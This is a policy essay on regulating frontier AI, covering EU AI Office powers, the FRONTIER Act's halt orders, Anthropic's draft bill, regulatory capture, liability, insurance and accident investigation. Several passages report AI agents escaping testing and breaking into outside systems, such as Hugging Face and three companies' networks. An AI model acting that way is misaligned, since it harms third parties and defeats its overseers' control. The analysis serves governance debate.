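Quick reviews don't seem to be dangerous in themselves. Easy cases probably get them, and problems arise when a reviewer still has doubts at the deadline. An AI regulator could have deadlines too, but a reviewer with an unanswered question should be able to extend one by giving written reasons.

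The FDA's pace would still be too slow for AI. The agency aims to decide on most standard new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, and developers often replace a model sooner than that. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A frontier developer could similarly get approval for routine updates within stated limits, and return to the regulator when a model gained a dangerous new ability.

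The cost of review should be less of a problem for developers in the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier than it was for small drug companies. A $50 million review fee would be 0.5 percent of the $10 billion in spending that puts a developer in that tier.

### What the European Commission can do

China has required public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before launch since August 2023. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires approval before a company sells a general-purpose AI model, but the EU does have powers to inspect and to stop. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, lists the main articles, which allow the Commission to:

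- demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91)
- evaluate a model itself, for instance when the documents aren't enough (Article 92)
- request corrective measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model (Article 93)

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include refusing access for an evaluation. For a developer with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

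The first use of these powers shows why compulsory access matters. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Euronews reporting that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies.

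Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It reportedly wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU.

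The companies can plausibly argue that the law doesn't cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent loose in another company's servers is certainly outside the laboratory, but nobody intended it to be there, so the exemption may still apply.

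The Commission can also argue that the Act applies before a model is sold. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is beyond the Act just because they keep it in-house. The Commission probably has a good case if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, and a reasonable one if the developer later sold it there. Its case would be much weaker for a prototype that was never released outside the company.

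Whoever wins, legislators should fix the exemption. It suits a university group training a small model, but not agents that can attack strangers' computers before anyone has decided to release them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Drug law also exempts early laboratory work, but only until the company wants to involve people outside the laboratory. AI law could end its exemption for tests in which an agent has, or could plausibly get, internet access.

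Martino Lena identifies another weakness: however many documents the AI Office collects, developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena would have developers disclose these choices in a standard public format, without telling them what to choose. That would help outsiders compare companies, but the FDA goes further. It often discusses the design of the main trials with a company in advance, including what result would count as success, so the company can't pick a flattering measure afterwards. The AI Office could do the same with dangerous-capability tests.

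### Whether the order or the court should come first

The power to stop a product matters most when there is little time, and American proposals disagree about who should have to persuade whom. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model and argue about it later:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
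2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

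An order can cover development and internal use as well as sales, so it could have stopped the tests from which agents escaped. It also covers new models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, including distilled models that can fall below the bill's computing threshold. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

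Anthropic prefers to require a court's approval before anyone can block a model. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a suspension (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The first suspension would last 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluator who had examined the model.

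| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| When a judge considers it | After a final order, which may come up to 45 days into the halt | Before the halt |
| What the judge asks | Whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful | Whether Commerce has proved its case |
| Who licenses outside evaluators | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, for the strictest tier | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
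| Whether Commerce can set standards for evaluators | Yes | No |

Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

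The draft is stronger in some respects. Hashim credits it with better provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would include many capable models that the Act misses.

Anthropic also has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, because an export-control order shut down its models for nineteen days. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the court step in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino compared the step to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers and said the power to halt a model needs guarding against abuse, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that officials never use the power.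 Cimino also said the draft bill would leave export controls in place.

That last point undermines the draft's main attraction for Anthropic. If export controls remain, a hostile administration could use them to repeat the nineteen-day shutdown and bypass the new court procedure. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It bars every official, including the president, from using other powers to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason could still use those powers.

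Mowshowitz thinks a dangerous model has to be taken offline before anyone argues the case, and this seems right. A judge can act within hours when a gas leak threatens a factory, because the danger is well understood. A technical dispute over whether a model is about to do something catastrophic could take weeks, and if a court has to rule first, the model keeps running in the meantime. The uncertainty would favor the company, which has most of the evidence. Drug law keeps a new product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and it is hard to see why a more dangerous technology should be regulated more leniently.

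The FRONTIER Act should still give companies faster access to a judge. As written, the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could halt its best model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but losing 45 days of sales could be enough to make a company obedient. Congress could let a judge hear a challenge within a week while the order stays in force, which would protect companies from abuse without leaving a dangerous model running.

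### Capture

Companies have a reason to capture a regulator with this much power, which means getting it to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The clearest examples of capture come from nuclear power.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow, and some of its own experts doubted its rules on emergency cooling. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency. The split was sensible but insufficient. Five years later, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found the NRC "unable to fulfill its responsibility" for safety with the organization, staff and attitudes it then had. Many of the staff had come from the old agency and brought its habits with them.

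When the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant. Its report, *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), describes how regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electric power, decided that they needn't, and asked the operators to draft the justification. The loss of power after the tsunami led to the meltdowns. The safety agency also knew of measures for such emergencies that the United States had introduced after the September 11 attacks, but didn't pass them on. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

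Japan then created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath. This was the first time it had blocked a restart under the new safety standards. One refusal doesn't prove that the regulator is independent, but it is encouraging given the old agency's record.

The FDA has had problems too. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, found that of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the agency's eleven outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. A congressional inquiry later criticized how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

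Company fees now cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs, but two features of the system limit the risk of capture. A drug company can't take its application and fee to a more lenient agency, whereas an AI developer under the FRONTIER Act could change verifiers. The fee is also the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Companies renegotiate the fee program with the agency every five years, and the more realistic danger is that they use those talks to press for faster reviews.

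Capture is therefore a good reason to separate safety regulation from industry promotion, but a weak reason to prefer private inspectors, who depend on the industry more directly. Current plans for AI combine regulation and promotion. The FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The EU's AI Office is supposed to both encourage European AI and police it. Congress took twenty years to learn that this arrangement was a mistake for nuclear power. It would be better to put an AI regulator in an independent commission than in a department that also promotes AI exports.

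Legal independence doesn't protect a regulator from a president, though. In May 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its model of radiation risk, rewrite its regulations and reorganize its staff, with cuts in some areas. Weeks later he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

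Part of the order's complaint is fair. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so delay costs the applicant more than the agency, and the order proposes capping those charges. But combining a fixed deadline with staff cuts risks producing the kind of last-minute approvals that went badly at the FDA. Commissioners who can be fired without explanation also have less reason to refuse a project the White House wants. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the safety record won't show for many years whether the changes did harm. The changes may also weaken the industry's private inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose warnings operators take seriously partly because the NRC can close a plant.

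### Whether governments have the staff

The other common objection is that officials lack the skills. The closest governments have to AI inspectors is a few testing institutes, whose resources don't match their legal powers. The figures below are from around 2025, and some of these bodies have probably changed since.

| Body | Size | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | None; companies give access voluntarily |
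| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million a year | None of its own; companies sign agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, only some of whom work on the safety of general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict and fine |
| US NRC, for comparison | About 2,800 staff for 94 reactors | Licenses, inspects and closes plants |

The British institute shows that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, though they have no legal right to see one. Javorsky notes that by April 2024, months after the institute's launch, Google DeepMind was the only major developer that had agreed to an evaluation. Others agreed later, and by the end of that year the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the companies still decide when the testers get access and to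 what.

A regulator could do serious work with a small technical staff. A hundred people shared among six leading developers would be about 17 per company, compared with the NRC's roughly 30 employees per reactor. Pay is a bigger obstacle. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for a government but modest for a frontier developer. Some good researchers will accept that for the access and the public purpose, particularly if the regulator can stop a company from going ahead. A regulator that could only write reports would find it harder to keep them.

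Europe has the legal powers and could get some of the expertise from outside. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the AI Office doesn't need to employ every specialist. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. This would require far more people than one-off evaluations, and a fee on developers, set by law and owed whatever the result, could pay for them.

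## The case for liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Supporters of liability think the state can make AI safer without employing the experts a regulator would need. Courts would make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, the law would make companies insure against it, and insurers would hire the experts because their own money is at risk. Unlike an audit or a license, this approach also compensates people who get hurt.

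Liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds suit accidents that happen fairly often and cost millions. They work much less well for the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent, because nobody could pay for the damage.

### An inspector with money at stake

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, gives the current version of the argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that passes a dangerous developer earns its fee and might lose its license later. An insurer that passes one has to pay any resulting claims, but it loses the customer if it exaggerates the danger. The insurer's money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer and to demand repairs.

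Weil would amend the bill so that insurers do the verifying. The government would set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires officials to judge a model. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more for cover.

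Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when bad wiring burned a building down. American car insurers fund crash ratings that cover how well a car avoids pedestrians, which car buyers may not care much about. LawAI, the same institute, explains the incentive with the example of a fire-resistant house. The house also protects the neighbors, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets most of it.

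Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper sponsored by Fathom, describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the attackers.

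Insurers sometimes prefer not to inspect their clients' systems. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an insurer that finds a security flaw in a client's network and does nothing about it can face a claim itself. Clients also hesitate to share internal data that the insurer might later use to refuse payment. A financial stake gives insurers a motive to inspect but not the access they need. A law that made developers buy insurance should therefore also give insurers the access to records, staff and systems that the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers.

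### How much cover changes a company's mind

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.3 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $0.5 billion, so it is worth buying.

An uninsured developer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes. A 1 percent annual risk of losing everything therefore costs it an expected $0.1 billion a year. Halving the risk saves it only $0.05 billion a year, so it won't buy a safety measure that does this if the measure costs more than that.

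Now suppose the developer must carry insurance at a fair premium, equal to the insurer's expected payout. With $20 billion of cover, the premium is $0.2 billion. The developer could still lose its own assets, since the harm is far larger than the cover.

| Insurance | Yearly cost of the risk to the developer | Cost with the precaution | Saving | Does it spend $0.3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
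| None | $0.10 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion | No |
| $20 billion | $0.30 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion | Yes |

The developer breaks even at $50 billion of cover, so a legislature needn't require the full $100 billion. But it would have to require far more than developers have now. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In this example, that much insurance would make a $300 million precaution worth $1.5 million a year more to the developer.

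The result also depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and cutting the premium. If it charges every developer the same premium, a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful and has even less reason to take care than an uninsured one. The insurer must be able to pay, too, because one with $20 billion of its own has little reason to worry about the other $80 billion of a $100 billion loss.

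### How nuclear insurance works

The United States has required insurance against a very large industrial accident since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear power, pays the public in layers, described in NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and other pages from the regulator:

1. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With 95 reactors in the pool, NRC puts this layer at about $15 billion. The owners may also have to pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent.
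3. Above roughly $16 billion, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

Victims can claim from a large fund that remains available if the plant's owner goes bankrupt. In an accident that the NRC declares "extraordinary", the owner also gives up some of its usual legal defenses, which makes claims easier to win. But the NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify.

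In return, victims lose any right to payment above the cap, and they may wait a long time to be paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that an owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the whole second layer would take nearly seven years. Once claims use up 15 percent of the pool, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

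No American accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. Fukushima is a better guide to the cost of a bad accident. TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, or over $60 billion, which is about four times the American pool.

The 1957 cap was meant partly to attract investors, who wouldn't build reactors without it. It subsidizes owners, who don't pay for the risk above $16 billion. The second layer doesn't directly reward careful owners, because owners of well-run and badly run reactors owe the same amount. But it gives owners a reason to worry about each other's safety, which helps explain why they accept peer inspection.

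Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which each developer would pay part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. Suppose six developers like the one in the example each have $10 billion, and all are liable for a disaster that any one of them causes. The precaution now saves the risky developer $0.05 billion a year and its five rivals a combined $0.25 billion, for a total of $0.3 billion, which is exactly what the precaution costs.

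The risky developer still wouldn't buy insurance on its own, so the others would need a way to make it do so. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests an insurer that the developers own jointly, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Dattani has an interest in the idea, having co-founded an AI insurance company, but the idea is sensible. It would let developers penalize a careless rival financially, which the White House accord does not.

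CSIS points out that AI is harder to insure this way than reactors, which are few and stay in one place. A fault in a widely used model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, and there would be disputes over whether it was one accident or thousands. Insurers and the drug company Merck spent years in court over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. Any AI scheme should define what triggers payments from the pool before an accident happens.

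### Paying people without finding fault

The American vaccine fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the business, so in 1986 Congress sent most injury claims to a special program and gave the makers broad protection from being sued.

An injured person files a petition against the health department, and a special master, an official of the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the case. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the person has to show that it did. In neither case does the person have to show that anybody was careless. A tax of 75 cents per dose pays for the fund, and payments for pain and suffering and death benefits are each capped at $250,000 (PolicyRisk, 2026).

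People had filed 30,096 petitions with the program by August 2026, according to the federal agency that runs it (HRSA, 2026). Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 qualified for compensation. The program has paid about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 for each successful petition.

Claimants do better now than those totals suggest. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, and 85 percent of them led to payment. The health department had not conceded 860 of the successful cases, and 691 of those ended in a settlement, so many people were paid without anyone deciding whether the vaccine had hurt them.

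A second federal fund shows how much a fund's design matters. It covers treatments used in public-health emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines, and doesn't require proof of fault either. But the agency's own staff decide the claims, claimants have only a year to file, and the fund doesn't pay for a lawyer. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) counts 14,760 claims and 8,004 decisions by June 2026, with 90 claims paid. Many claims were filed without the necessary medical records, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but a fund that pays about 1 percent of the claims it decides is a poor substitute for the right to sue.

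A fund like the first one would suit driverless cars. It is usually obvious when a car has hit someone, and a person with a broken hip shouldn't have to prove that the software was defective. Such a fund would suit chatbots less well, because the dispute is often entirely about what part the chatbot played in someone's illness or death.

Careful and careless makers also pay the same vaccine tax, so it gives them no reason to make vaccines safer. That matters less for vaccines because the FDA has to approve them. A fund for driverless cars should charge each company according to its crash record and leave injured people free to sue for losses above what the fund pays.

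### What an injured American can do now

Without a fund, an injured person usually has to sue. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new AI rules. But Eastland found few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

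Someone harmed by an AI system would usually sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that the injured person generally has to name a well-established precaution that the developer skipped, and prove that it would have prevented the harm. New dangers have few well-established precautions, so these claims are hardest to win when the technology is new. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness, would remove the need to identify a skipped precaution. Applying it to everything people do with a model would go too far, because developers would then pay for many crimes they couldn't have stopped. It makes more sense for harm that an agent causes without being told to, such as hacking a stranger's servers during a test.

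In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was looking for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent to blame. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of repaying a loss. Tesla said it would appeal.

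The case depended partly on crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The private lawsuit produced evidence that the police investigation had not. But doing so took six years and an expensive expert, and if the plaintiffs had settled early, the public might never have heard about the data.

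The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are among those suing OpenAI, which has argued that the teenager misused the product. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), counted more than a dozen private suits and reported that eight state attorneys general had sued on October 14, after Florida did so in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

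State suits have an advantage over private ones, because an attorney general can afford to litigate for years and can ask a court to change how a product works. But penalties usually go to the state, so families still have to bring their own cases.

Many companies' terms force customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's American consumer terms have included such a clause, with a short period for opting out. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple badly hurt in an Uber had to arbitrate because their daughter had accepted Uber's terms while ordering food on one of their phones. Passengers in driverless taxis could easily end up in the same position.

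Arbitration clauses generally don't bind bystanders, such as the woman Cruise's car dragged or the two people the Tesla hit. For customers, though, arbitration usually means no jury and no public record, so evidence like Tesla's crash data might stay private. Congress banned forced arbitration of sexual assault and harassment claims in 2022. It could do the same for injuries caused by autonomous systems.

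### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products will make some claims much easier. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

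Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets while it is used. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use
- the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, and a defect seems likely

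The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Still, they are a good remedy when the company holds all the evidence. Under these rules, Tesla could have lost the argument over whether the car was defective by failing to produce the crash data. Companies also can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could help AI developers, whose models often surprise them, but it is narrower for a product the maker still controls, because the test then covers the whole period of control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could therefore be liable for a defect that researchers became able to discover only after the launch.

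The directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have done so after OpenAI's models broke in. A maker can also defend itself by proving that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service, and the models were being tested at the time. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

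A second law might have filled some of these gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, partly by presuming in some cases that a company's fault had caused what its AI did, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act was enough.

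Kokalari's answer doesn't work for victims, because the AI Act's fines don't compensate them. Liability rules are not obviously hostile to the industry, since Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested them for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Whether insurers will sell the cover

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. More than 60 American insurers have filed to exclude it from standard business policies, and state officials have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS. One proposed exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover over a mere allegation that it used a chatbot. Specialist insurers do sell AI policies, but the limits are usually $25 million to $50 million.

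Insurers have little to base a price on. CSIS lists losses from AI errors and disputes that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover that settlement.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Insurers can set a high price at first and lower it as they learn. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it make them price severe AI risks too. This exercise would cost little and be useful even if Congress never required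 insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance scholars cited by CSIS, expect a market to develop without much help.

Weil also argues that if a developer can't afford its premium, the system is working. That is right when the premium reflects real danger, but if insurers refuse to sell because they don't understand the product, a compulsory rule would ban safe companies along with reckless ones.

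Legislators could avoid this by first requiring an amount of cover that insurers already sell, then raising it on a schedule. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they could pay $5 million, less than the $8 million the woman in the Cruise crash reportedly received. The state could raise its requirement now. For frontier developers, CSIS cites an industry report that outlines about $500 million of private cover, with a shared pool in the low tens of billions of dollars above it.

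The law should also define who counts as an insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive that keeps the risk adds no outside money or outside inspector, so it shouldn't satisfy the insurance requirement.

### Harms that nobody could pay for

Insurance fails when a harm is large enough to bankrupt the insurer as well as the company it insures. Weil accepts this and would require cover only for harms that private money can pay for. According to Sellers, Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

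Trout (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers fees based on how risky they are. This could pay for larger disasters, but officials would have to judge that risk themselves, and much of the appeal of using insurers was that officials wouldn't have to. Trout also concedes that a government couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

Weil's best idea for these dangers is to punish near misses. Suppose the developer in the example has a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss, ten times its chance of a catastrophe. Charging it $10 billion for each near miss would cost it an expected $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer could just about pay the $10 billion, and it would have to pay before a catastrophe killed anyone.

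American courts probably couldn't impose such a sum as punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual loss would be constitutional, and a near miss causes little loss. A legislature could instead set large fines for serious escapes and let a regulator impose them. Smaller fines would also help, and setting them wouldn't require knowing the exact odds of a catastrophe.

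Weil expects the precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, to reduce the worst risks as well. This is plausible for hacking but less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because that danger might produce no claims before the first attack. Compulsory insurance is therefore a good addition to a regulator that can stop a model, but it can't replace one.

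### Why the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives text takes the opposite approach to Weil's and protects licensed verifiers from almost any claim over a catastrophe. People can sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. They must prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and they can't demand documents until the verifier has had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case. A verifier that followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance can't be found to have committed willful misconduct.

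Suppose a verifier knowingly signs a false report, and the model it approved then destroys $5 billion worth of hospital computer systems without physically injuring anyone. The hospitals could sue the developer but not the verifier.

The case for giving verifiers some protection is reasonable. A firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment can't risk a $100 billion judgment, and without a shield there might be no verifiers to license. But the bill goes much further than it needs to. Its definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. The bill's immunity section creates no compensation fund, whereas people harmed by those vaccines can at least apply to one, though it pays badly.

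Congress could keep verifiers in business by capping their liability for carelessness at, say, ten times their fee. A verifier that charged $5 million would then owe at most $50 million, and specialist insurers already sell that much coverage. A verifier that knew its report was false should get no cap and no immunity.

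## The case for independent accident investigation and protected reporting

A company that expects a lawsuit after an accident has good reason to say little about it, and the employee who made the mistake has good reason not to report it. Other companies then can't learn from the accident and may repeat it. Supporters of independent investigation want investigators with no stake in the findings to determine why accidents happen. They also want people to be able to report their own errors without risking their careers.

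Airlines are the best example of independent accident investigation and protected reporting working well. Ouyang, in *Stratospheric safety standards*, cites an industry figure from 2022 implying that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. Much of this safety also comes from regulation, training and better engines. The approach should transfer fairly well to driverless cars, which crash in public, but it may work less well for AI models, which can fail in ways that only their developers see.

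### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress moved the board out of the department in 1974. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, legislators reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

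Two recent accidents support that reasoning. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after takeoff, because four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers, and also found that the FAA's inspections had been ineffective. A year later, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB listed the FAA first in its statement of the cause. The FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. An investigator who reported to the same cabinet secretary as the FAA would have found it awkward to criticize the agency in either case.

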